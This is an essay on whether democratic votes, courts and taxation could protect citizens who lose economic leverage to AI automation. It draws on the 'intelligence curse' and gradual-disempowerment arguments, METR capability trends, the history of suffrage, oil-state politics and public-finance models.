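# Can votes and courts protect citizens who have lost all economic leverage to AI?

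## The claim that democratic rights rest on economic leverage

Citizens of a democracy hold two kinds of power over their government. Formal power, such as a vote, a legal right or an office, comes from rules and works the same way whatever its holder's economic weight, so a pensioner's vote counts as much as a billionaire's. Economic leverage is the power people have because others would be worse off without their work, taxes or spending. A general strike is the clearest example, but leverage usually works without any threat, because a government that depends on income tax has its own reasons to keep taxpayers healthy, educated and employed.

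Citizens of most democracies have had both votes and economic leverage, which makes it hard to tell how much each has protected them. If AI systems come to do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, citizens would still have their votes but would lose most of their leverage. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in a series of essays, The Intelligence Curse (2025), that states and companies would then lose their incentive to invest in people. It is an open question whether votes and courts would still protect people in that situation.

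The fear is that the rules will formally remain, humans will hold office and elections will happen on schedule, but none of this will make much difference to how ordinary people live. This is narrower than the general worry about AI and jobs. Someone who loses a job today votes alongside millions of people whose work the state still taxes, and may well find another job, so unemployment alone leaves citizens' leverage mostly in place. The scenario also differs from a coup, in which someone takes power by breaking the rules, and from an AI takeover, in which the AI systems themselves take power.

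### An argument about incentives

Drago and Laine's case comes down to four premises:

1. Powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and large bureaucracies, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in a return, usually as taxes or profits, and people can threaten an actor's hold on power.
2. AI that does people's work more cheaply ends the return.
3. Without the return there is no incentive to invest in people, and the investments that stop include the courts, free speech and orderly government that give rights their force.
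4. Over the long run incentives like these tend to win, so rights that nobody in power needs to honour erode.

The name "intelligence curse" plays on the resource curse, the contested finding that resource-rich countries tend to have worse government, less democracy or slower growth. Governments would still collect taxes, but from AI companies and their corporate customers. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. That share was 11.5% in the average OECD state in 2022, and a rise towards the share that oil states get from oil would be a sign that the curse is taking hold.

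The argument introduces rights in its third premise. Drago and Laine list courts that protect property and laws that protect speech, along with schools and roads, among the things a state provides to make its citizens productive. They consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers, and reply that even if they do, nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools. The same reasoning applies to judges. People may want fair hearings as much as ever, but the state may have less reason to pay for them.

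The fourth premise is the least secure. Drago and Laine partly concede this, since cultures and governments have a lot of inertia and incentives don't determine what happens. They rely on history to argue that incentives shape institutions in the long run. The historian Ian Morris has argued that social structures and values changed with the shift from foraging to farming and again with industry. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes and colleagues add that states can only keep structures that survive competition with rival states. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small chariot-riding elite. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and inequality fell. These examples make it plausible that institutions follow technology, but they are little evidence of how quickly. The speed matters because a right that outlived its economic basis by a century would last long enough to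 protect everyone now alive.

### Voting as one of the threats to power

The argument so far has an obvious hole, because the first premise gives powerful actors two reasons to care about people and AI removes only one. Drago and Laine themselves put voting under the other, along with credible threats to a regime. A politician whom a million unemployed people can vote out still has a reason to please them.

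The argument therefore needs a step from lost returns to a weaker vote. Drago and Laine never set out this step in one place, but they supply its parts. In the essay on the social contract, they write that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". On this view, a vote has force only if citizens have leverage to back it. They add that people without money struggle to press demands, that AI makes surveillance and enforcement from the top much easier, including through automated armies, and that a state which taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind states that do not. Citizens would still have the vote under these conditions, but leaders would find it easier to ignore or harder to act on.

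Drago and Laine call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for breaking the curse, but they also write that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". Both can be true because democracy gives citizens a way out without guaranteeing that it lasts. Under an autocracy, people have only the threat of revolt, which Drago and Laine expect AI to take away, and a ruler who bought off a revolt with welfare could always return to repression. Voters in a working democracy can override business interests and pass laws as long as politicians who lose elections still lose their jobs. Those laws become unstable later, when the people enforcing them no longer gain anything from the people they protect.

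Their programme therefore has three parts. "Avert" means building technical defences against AI catastrophes, so that nobody has grounds to centralise control of AI. "Diffuse" means spreading AI tools that make people more productive, so that they keep their economic leverage for longer. "Democratize" means tying institutions more closely to citizens, which matters more as that leverage declines.

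Drago and Laine admit that human augmentation is not a permanent fix. They expect that eventually few people will be able to compete, and most will live from owning parts of the AI economy, perhaps through personal AI agents whose earnings count as their owner's income. People would then depend on democratic institutions more than ever, just when the argument from incentives gives the least reason to trust them. Ownership does not solve this problem, because it is also a legal right that somebody has to enforce. Drago and Laine reply that they refuse to consider only permanent solutions, and that a society that reaches that point free and democratic will be wiser and better equipped. That is reasonable as a plan for the next decade or two, but they offer mostly hope for the period after it.

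### What voters would have to pass, and by when

The "Democratize" proposals are more concrete than the theory around them, and some are technologies. "Digital advocates" would be AI models of citizens' values and opinions that policymakers could consult on any question. Drago and Laine imagine a politician learning as much from them as if Tocqueville had spent a year travelling among the voters. AI could also audit government, for instance through a public platform that identifies which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they wanted. AI auditors might check confidential records without leaking them, which human auditors find hard to guarantee.

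Drago and Laine's remaining proposals are laws. They want campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption rules and a more competent bureaucracy. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because an executive that acts at AI speed is in practice unchecked if a lawsuit takes years. And they want governments to start preparing for a population that earns little before anyone knows whether the preparation will be needed. Governments could set up a sovereign wealth fund that holds public stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage directly to citizens, or a constitution could require government to meet basic needs.

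These reforms would be hard to get through a legislature. Politicians who won under the current campaign finance rules would have to change those rules. Corrupt or gridlocked states need the reforms most and are least likely to adopt them. Drago and Laine likewise warn that weak democracies "will crumble under the weight of AGI" (AI that can do everything a human can). Time is also limited, because legislators have the strongest motive to give voters more power while they still need voters. A campaign finance law needs one majority, but a constitutional duty usually needs much more, and a wealth fund needs years to build up its stakes.

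Drago and Laine thought there was time, based on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes with a given probability. Drago and Laine wrote that, on the trend of early 2025, AI would take almost seven years to reach a horizon of one month at 80% success, and almost nine to reach one year. Horizons were then doubling about every seven months, according to METR (2026), so seven years is roughly twelve doublings.

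The pace has since picked up. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that the best models now complete tasks of about a human work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Twelve doublings at that rate take about three years and seven months. If the faster rate had applied from early 2025, the one-month mark would fall in late 2028 instead of around the end of 2031, a wait shorter than one American presidential term. Drago and Laine had warned that the curse would be much worse if a society woke up to full automation and went through it within a single election cycle.

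The doubling time looks like the more reliable of these numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, restoring the uncertainty about human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The pace may also change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports on a METR assessment of Anthropic, in which METR thought AI had probably driven much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence.

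But people lose leverage when employers stop needing them, and a time horizon does not measure that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring, closer to what a new hire could do than to the work of someone who knows the job. Drago and Laine had made the same point and expected vague, context-rich work to take longer to automate, and newer evidence supports them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

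*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, extrapolations of METR's chart give time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, and Naam finds the gap widening. So the window Drago and Laine describe has shrunk by about half on the measure they chose, but it may be considerably longer for the messier work that keeps most people employed. Nobody has a good estimate of when that second window will close, and a legislature that waited for one would probably start too late on the constitutional duty and the wealth fund.

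### When AI also runs the administration

Drago and Laine's scenario requires leaders who stop caring about voters. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how votes could lose their force without anyone deciding that they should. They argue that humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover.

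Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which citizens keep a state in line: explicitly, through elections and other formal channels, and implicitly, because the state cannot function without people. Citizens pay taxes and mostly comply without coercion, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on people does more than elections to keep states in line, and that this is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

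AI would replace people in each of these roles, and the effect on voting is indirect. Politicians might ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to draft it and even what the existing law is. Other AI systems would carry it out. An oversight board would find the reasoning behind a decision too complex to review, or would need more AI to review it. Governments would have good reasons for each step, such as cutting costs, reducing petty corruption and keeping up with rival states. In the milder version, crime falls and services improve. Citizens still vote, but the people they elect have less and less to decide. This would probably be harder to protest against than a president ignoring an election result, since no rule has been broken and nobody in particular is to blame.

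Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to doubt one of Drago and Laine's remedies. If citizens come to live on money that the state collects from AI companies, the state gains economic leverage over the citizens. A wealth fund with a legal duty to pay out would reduce that leverage for as long as the state honours the duty.

Most of this argument is reasoning about mechanisms, with oil-funded states as the main real-world parallel, and it describes what might happen throughout. Its weakest step is the inference that an elected government loses control once AI drafts and administers the law. Ministers still influence policy even though they already depend on civil servants who know far more than they do.

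### Who would lose power

The AI strategy researcher Tom Davidson challenged that step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. Davidson grants that states lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no value. But he argues that if AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people directing it want, those who hold formal power over the state keep it. Those who own capital also keep their power, because AI systems that earn no wages leave all income to human owners. Power would then be concentrated in a few hands. For everyone to lose out, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have to compete so fiercely that they gave up control themselves, even though truthful AI advisers were telling them what was coming. Davidson guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or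 a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. Much in the United Kingdom is still done in the King's name, for example. The tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from medieval collectors, but the King can no longer spend what it collects as medieval kings could. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, and asks Davidson to say whom "aligned" AI would be aligned to. Kulveit argues that humans would end up merely approving the AI's decisions if it served the United States government as a whole, while an AI that served the president personally would mean the republic had become a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would fight.

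Davidson gives a good answer by asking why officeholders who can see this coming would not change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really serves the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. The best case for citizens without leverage would be an AI civil service that follows the constitution because its makers built it to. But somebody would have to build it that way at a time when the people in charge might prefer an AI that obeys them. Another commenter objected to the royal example because English kings did not gradually accept a ceremonial role; Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example still fits voters rather well, because it shows that an office can keep its forms for centuries after losing its power.

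Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit is about whether presidents and chief executives would also lose control. Both expect most people's influence to be at risk. A smaller exchange in the same thread bears more directly on rights. Kulveit had said that property and redistribution would make people depend more heavily on the state, and Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings but can still work does not starve, while a pensioner who loses the pension might. Wages are a fallback when a right fails, and a single failure can ruin people who have no wages.

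Davidson thinks many of the problems of oversight would be solved if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests, an idea close to Drago and Laine's digital advocates. Kulveit, in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects such representatives to help only at the margin, because companies and governments will have them too and will pay for stronger ones. A person who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its lawyers, who are better but still human. A cheap personal model would probably lose to a corporate one with a vast computing budget. Corporate AIs could also share information and coordinate, while millions of personal AIs would each pursue a different user's aims. Kulveit admits that nobody has a proper theory of how AIs of unequal strength would bargain, and concludes that people would need something like a state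 committed to empowering its citizens.

One commenter had already proposed a version of this, in which every citizen would have an equally powerful AI delegate in a government-run assembly and the government would ban unregulated competition outside it. The government would have to impose that ban on the companies that by then paid most of its taxes.

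## What the history of the vote and of oil states shows

People who win a right because the powerful need or fear them may keep it long after the powerful have stopped doing either. Drago and Laine's argument requires leverage to matter for keeping rights as well as for winning them. Economists and historians have studied in detail how working men won the vote. They know much less about whether people who already vote would lose their rights if they lost their leverage, because no rich democracy has gone through such a loss. Oil states are the closest comparison, but an awkward one.

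### Why elites extended the vote

The men who ran nineteenth-century Britain gave the vote to poorer men, even though they expected those men to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a way to make a promise of redistribution believable. In their model, a rich elite holds power, and a poor majority can take it by revolution only at certain moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war. At such a moment the elite can offer to tax itself and share the proceeds, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so they may revolt anyway. The vote is a better offer because it lets the poor majority set taxes in every later year, whether or not it could still revolt.

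Suppose, using invented numbers, that over all future years the elite would lose 30 in taxes under democracy, 50 through repression and 80 in a revolution. It would lose only 10 by making a temporary payment, but the poor would not accept that. The elite therefore concedes the vote. Now suppose that automated surveillance and policing cut the loss from repression to 5. The elite then refuses to concede the vote, even though the poor are just as numerous and a revolution would hurt the elite just as much.

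The result depends on the threat being temporary. If the poor could threaten revolt in most years, the elite would have to keep paying, and the poor could trust the payments without having a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal proposition that separates the two outcomes. Workers who expect AI to end their leverage are in the position of the British poor, so an institution that will last is worth more to them than a generous payment.

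British history fits the model fairly well. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Reform Act of 1867 followed a sharp downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for part of that. In Sweden, the Conservatives gave way on electoral reform in 1918, during an economic crisis, when they were worried by revolution in Russia and upheaval in Germany.

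Broader tests also support the theory, and they are stronger evidence than a few countries selected by its proponents. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that news of a revolution in a neighboring country would frighten an elite whatever was happening at home, and they found that suffrage reform was related to such scares. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) uses worldwide data going back to the first representative institutions, and also concludes that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it.

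In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico argue instead that an elite can choose to extend the vote without being threatened. Politicians who answer to a small electorate compete by giving favours to particular voters. A larger electorate pushes them towards programmes that benefit people in general, and most of the elite will vote for reform if those programmes are valuable enough. On this account, an elite with automated police might still want a broad electorate, as long as it wanted good public services and had no easier way to get them.

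Women's suffrage also fits the threat theory badly. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that 44% of the countries that enfranchised women did so gradually, after some men already had the vote. In those cases reform depended on politicians who faced competition and expected women to support their party. So parties in a working democracy can have reasons to give rights to people who threaten nobody. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered more than unrest in winning women the vote, but they point out that women's votes did little to move money from rich to poor. Citizens who lived on taxes from AI companies would be much more expensive to keep enfranchised.

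### Armies that needed everyone

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arise and last, and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. The paper's main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democratic. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because the strikes and riots that worried European elites did not depend on private guns.

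The review gives more weight to foreign enemies. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, whose work von Knebel cites, found that leaders could raise large armies more easily if they extended political rights to the men they called up. Ticchi and Vindigni treat the vote as a credible promise of redistribution to people who risk their lives for the state. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, and Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war triggered reform. But wars also bring taxes, shortages and unrest, so it is hard to separate the effect of soldiers' bargaining power from that of rioters.

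If the need for soldiers helped people win the vote, armies of drones would remove one reason for rulers to grant it, but they might not remove a reason to respect it once granted. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 nine years later. But those young people still worked and paid taxes, so the example shows only that rights can survive the loss of one kind of leverage.

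### What it takes to overturn a democracy

Some elites have taken the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and disenfranchised 2.8 million men the next year. Argentina introduced it in 1912 and had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000) extends their model to cover such reversals. In the model, a coup causes economic turmoil in which everyone loses income, and an elite mounts one when the taxes it would escape exceed the income it would lose. Coups are therefore more likely in recessions, when there is less income to lose.

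Suppose that 5 of the 30 in taxes owed by the elite in the earlier example is due this year and 25 later. If a coup would cost the elite 40, democracy is safe. If a coup would cost 27, democracy survives only if voters cut this year's taxes by at least 3. If a coup would cost 20, voters cannot prevent it, because even if they waive this year's taxes, the elite still expects to pay 25 later. Voters could promise to keep later taxes low, but they would have every reason to break that promise once the danger had passed, just as the elite would have stopped its payments.

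The elite refused the vote when repression cost little, but it withdraws an existing vote only if a coup also costs it less than the taxes. AI could make a coup less costly, because strikes can stop an economy that runs on workers, while an automated economy might keep earning. Taxes would probably be higher too, since voters in the model choose higher taxes when inequality is greater and when taxing does less damage to production. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracies to be harder to consolidate in resource-rich countries for the second reason, because even heavy taxes don't reduce the amount of oil in the ground.

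*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. Carvalho expects that elites who no longer depended on workers would want to reverse reforms such as public education, but calls the scenario a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out much that might stop a coup. In it, the elite acts as one person and its coups always succeed, so no soldier or judge can refuse to go along. The model also doesn't cover the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which elections continue but matter less. The model is most useful for showing which changes would make an existing democracy less safe.

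Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that voters can make democracy safer by sharing out assets once, through schooling or land reform, because a more equal society will later demand less in tax. The risky time is between passing such a law and carrying it out, when the elite can still act to keep its property. They explain the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 partly in this way. After the Chilean coup, 43% of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated went back to its previous owners or otherwise left the reform. Drago and Laine's wealth fund would have a long gap of this kind, which is a reason to start it while the economy still needs workers and a coup would be expensive.

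### Oil money and autocracy

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, and little on taxing its people's work. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, describes the best-known test of oil's political effects, which the political scientist Michael Ross published in 2001. Ross followed 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on fuel exports scored lower on a standard scale of democracy. Silje Aslaksen later compared each country with itself over time and estimated that a 10% rise in the value of oil extraction as a share of GDP goes with a long-run fall of about half a point on a seven-point scale of political rights.

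Smith and Waldner think the case for a general oil curse is much weaker than the number of studies suggests. Early studies often failed to distinguish between oil making a country less democratic and oil helping an existing autocracy survive. The effect may exist only after the price rises of the 1970s, and some credible studies find no effect or even a benefit. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. In Smith and Waldner's analysis, any curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

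Those monarchies predate the oil. *Oil countries* (Paldam and Saadaoui, 2025) examines 18 OPEC members and associates that were poor when they found oil, and concludes that the new wealth mostly strengthened existing authoritarian rule. The six on the Arabian Peninsula were all kingdoms or emirates before oil and still are, and their average democracy score did not change on net between 1950 and 2018. None of the 18 was a settled democracy when the oil money arrived, so they are poor evidence on whether such money would destroy one.

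Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, address that question more directly. They found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic avoided this damage. This is probably the best support in the oil literature for the view that formal rights would hold.

The evidence from American states is less reassuring. Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe, whose study Smith and Waldner describe, looked at oil and coal states as far back as the late 1920s. They found that resource income was associated with lower taxes, less competitive elections for governor and larger vote shares for incumbents. Elections continued, but voters were less likely to remove incumbents. Private companies owned most of the oil and coal, as they would own most of the AI, so these states are a closer parallel than Saudi Arabia, at least in that respect.

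### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Resource income leaves a ruler wide choice in how to treat people. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept control of the oil wealth. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face. They argue that a credible danger of revolt pushed most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states.

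Omanis got better lives without a vote that could remove their ruler, so the comparison is evidence for the power of threats. Norway is the obvious case for the power of votes, though Norwegians have never had to defend their share of the oil with votes alone. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, fairly honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Its sovereign wealth fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. But oil brings in only about 30% of state revenue, and Norwegians still go to work and pay taxes.

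Other oil states also need their people more than a fully automated state would. They need workers to run the wells, ports and ministries, and a government that expects the oil to run out has a reason to train its people for other work. AI could remove both needs. On the other hand, oil money in a classic rentier state goes straight to the government from abroad, while AI profits would go to companies that the government would have to tax. A government that depended on a handful of very large taxpayers might be less independent than an oil monarchy, though that would not necessarily help ordinary citizens.

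### Why rich democracies have survived

Rich democracies very rarely collapse. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) compared countries by income, inequality and type of government from 1900 to 2017. Few developed countries were autocracies, and most of those were oil exporters. Boix also sees little evidence of democratic reversals in developed countries in recent years, despite more populism and less trust in politicians.

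Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not explain this. If everyone's income doubles, so do the taxes the elite would escape through a coup and the income it would lose, so its decision whether to stage one stays the same. Boix adds that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. A heavy tax hurts owners less if they can still buy nearly everything they want, and at some level of wealth paying it is easier than fighting the voters. Growth also gives poorer voters a reason to moderate their demands, so the rich fear them less.

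The point about extra money could carry over to an AI economy, and it might be stronger if AI made owners much richer. It would be weaker if owners wanted money for power or for competing with rivals, since those uses have no obvious limit. The second part of Boix's explanation depends on work. Twentieth-century factories needed semi-skilled workers, which raised wages, narrowed inequality and made universal suffrage easier for the rich to accept. AI that replaced labour completely would end the need for those workers and the effects that followed from it.

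In Boix's data, higher income reduces the harm that inequality does to democracy. But the high-income countries in the data have Gini indices of only about 20 to 45, on an inequality scale from 0 to 100. A society in which a small group owned the AI and nobody else earned anything could be far above that range. The oil exporters are also a warning, because they grew rich without a broad skilled workforce, although most were autocratic to begin with.

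Von Knebel argues that in the longer run, AI could erode democracies' competitive advantage over autocracies. Democracies spread partly because they grew faster, won more of their wars and handled information better than central planners did. If AI does the inventing, fighting and planning, autocracies may do these things just as well. Parts of this argument are shaky, since studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, and democracies may win wars mainly because they choose them carefully. Losing this advantage would also harm democracies slowly, and would not show when a particular country was in danger.

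Von Knebel cites a finding from Boese and colleagues (2021) that is more relevant to people who already live in a rich democracy. Economic development makes a country less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but it gives no protection once the slide has begun, and only about a fifth of the democracies that start sliding avoid a breakdown.

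## Whether voters without work could make AI owners pay

If elections are held on schedule and everyone accepts the results, including AI owners who might have the means to resist, a majority that has lost its wages could vote to tax the few people who own nearly everything. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) provides economists' standard model of how heavily the majority would tax them.

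In the model, the government taxes all income at one rate and divides the revenue equally among everyone. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay, unless the tax does too much damage to the economy. The median voter, whose preferred rate is in the middle, decides the outcome because that rate would beat any other in a majority vote. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so the median voter wants some tax, and wants more of it the further the median income falls below the average.

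A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that a tax at rate t destroys kt²/2 of average income, because people work less, hide money or invest elsewhere. The median voter then does best with

t = (1 − median/mean)/k

where k measures how fast taxing shrinks the tax base. With k = 1 and a median income at 70% of the mean, which is roughly the ratio for American households, the median voter wants a tax of 30%. If AI pushes the ratio down to 10%, the preferred tax rises to 90%. With a mean income of $100,000, a median voter who earned $10,000 would keep $1,000 of it and receive a payment of $49,500.

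Suppose owners can easily move their capital abroad, and this raises k to 3. The preferred tax falls back to 30%, and the same voter ends up with $23,500 instead of $50,500. Even a voter with no income would choose only 33%, because a higher rate would raise less money. The tax then depends much more on whether the country can keep its capital than on how poor the voters are.

### How high the tax could go

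The ratio could fall a long way, because most people own little that an automated economy would need. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell notes that 42% of Americans own no shares and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half. A cheap house would not help build or run robots. The American Gini index for income before redistribution is now 42, and Trammell thinks full automation could raise it to something like 95. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 63 in 2014.

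People may always want some things from other people, such as live concerts, and spending on these could keep wages up. Trammell concludes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that labour's share of income will probably still approach zero, partly because a concert takes time away from machine-made entertainment that may be much better. Wages could still rise in absolute terms, but the median voter in the model would want a high tax either way, because only the ratio matters.

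Full automation would also remove the main drawback of high taxes. Voters in Meltzer and Richard's model limit taxes because people work less when they keep less of what they earn. This would no longer matter if production didn't depend on anyone's work, and Trammell expects redistribution to get easier for as long as democracy lasts. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

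In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that in a model economy without labour, a government can bring everyone's spending as close to equal as it likes by taxing consumption heavily enough and sharing out the revenue, without discouraging investment. But their model has only one country, so owners can't move their capital abroad.

A majority might also act earlier, by voting against automation itself. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model voters who choose how much work to automate. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, majority rule produces less automation than the market would, and a system of one dollar, one vote may produce too much. Using American data, they find that the choice of political system could greatly change labour's share of income. But their voters are protecting wages they still earn,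 so this option is only useful before the jobs have gone.

### Whether majorities get their way

Meltzer and Richard assume that the median voter's choice becomes law. If so, countries should tax more and become more equal once they become democracies. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson tested this in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015). They found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income, but they found no reliable effect on inequality. They suggest that the rich may capture the political process, or that the middle class may direct public money to itself. The middle class would have less reason to do that if it lived on the same payments as the poor, but capture by the rich could easily get worse.

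The best-known evidence of capture comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for what affluent Americans and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the views of people on median incomes had almost no effect on which proposals became policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

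That near tie is encouraging for voters, but few of those disputes could have cost the rich most of their income. Gilens and Page also found that proposals supported by 80% of the public became policy only about 43% of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a new tax on AI, because owners only have to block it.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, expect inequality to make capture worse. Richer elites gain more influence and weaken democracy, which then does less to reduce inequality, so the elites get even richer. In the formula, by contrast, the tax always rises as the median voter gets poorer. No rich democracy has had a median income near a tenth of the mean, so there is no direct evidence on which effect would be stronger.

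Governments have usually found new ways to raise and share money when the economy changed. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax in the early twentieth and the value-added tax in the late twentieth, and thinks AI may well prompt another such innovation. Some of these responses came late, and all came while governments and employers still needed workers.

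### Taxing capital that can leave

Voters without work would first have to replace the taxes that governments now collect on work. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. In their technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of output, is

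(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital earns 40% of income. It falls to about 10% when capital earns 90%, and to 1% when capital earns 99%.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace this revenue mainly with taxes on consumption. A permanent 100% tax on purchases, which doubles every price, halves what existing fortunes and wages can buy. It does not discourage saving, because owners pay the same rate whether they spend now or in twenty years. It should also be harder to escape than a tax on machines, since owners would have to move abroad and spend their money there. Trammell argues that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is.

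However, the tax reaches only what owners spend. If they reinvest nearly everything, the revenue arrives late, and Trammell points out that ownership can keep concentrating until a few people own all the capital. Voters might then be comfortable but would depend on the state for nearly everything. Trammell therefore prefers a progressive tax on capital, even though it would slow growth.

Korinek and Lockwood would reserve taxes on AI capital for a later stage, when AI systems might use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. The government would then have to decide how much of the capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If people are less willing to shift consumption over time and capital returns 20%, the best rate rises to about 11%. Even a modest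 tax on fast-growing capital could pay for a great deal, but only if the capital stayed in the country.

Trammell gives several reasons to expect that AI owners could avoid a country's taxes by moving their capital elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. With a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. With a 100% return, this would take a year at most. Automated factories would not need skilled workers, so they could operate almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters and space. Land cannot be moved, but all natural resources together earn only about 5% of income.

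Countries could agree on a common tax. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes extending the existing international minimum tax, with higher rates on the most profitable companies. Trammell agrees that coordination is necessary but thinks automation will make it harder. Today's tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so larger countries can punish them without losing much themselves, but the economy of a haven full of robots could outgrow those of the countries that wanted to punish it.

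Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest taxing AI where people use it. Their token tax is a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that companies already use for billing. At a 10% rate, an AI company that charges a customer in Greece one dollar owes the Greek government ten cents, wherever the company's data centres are. Cloud providers would check the company's reported token counts against their own logs. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself.

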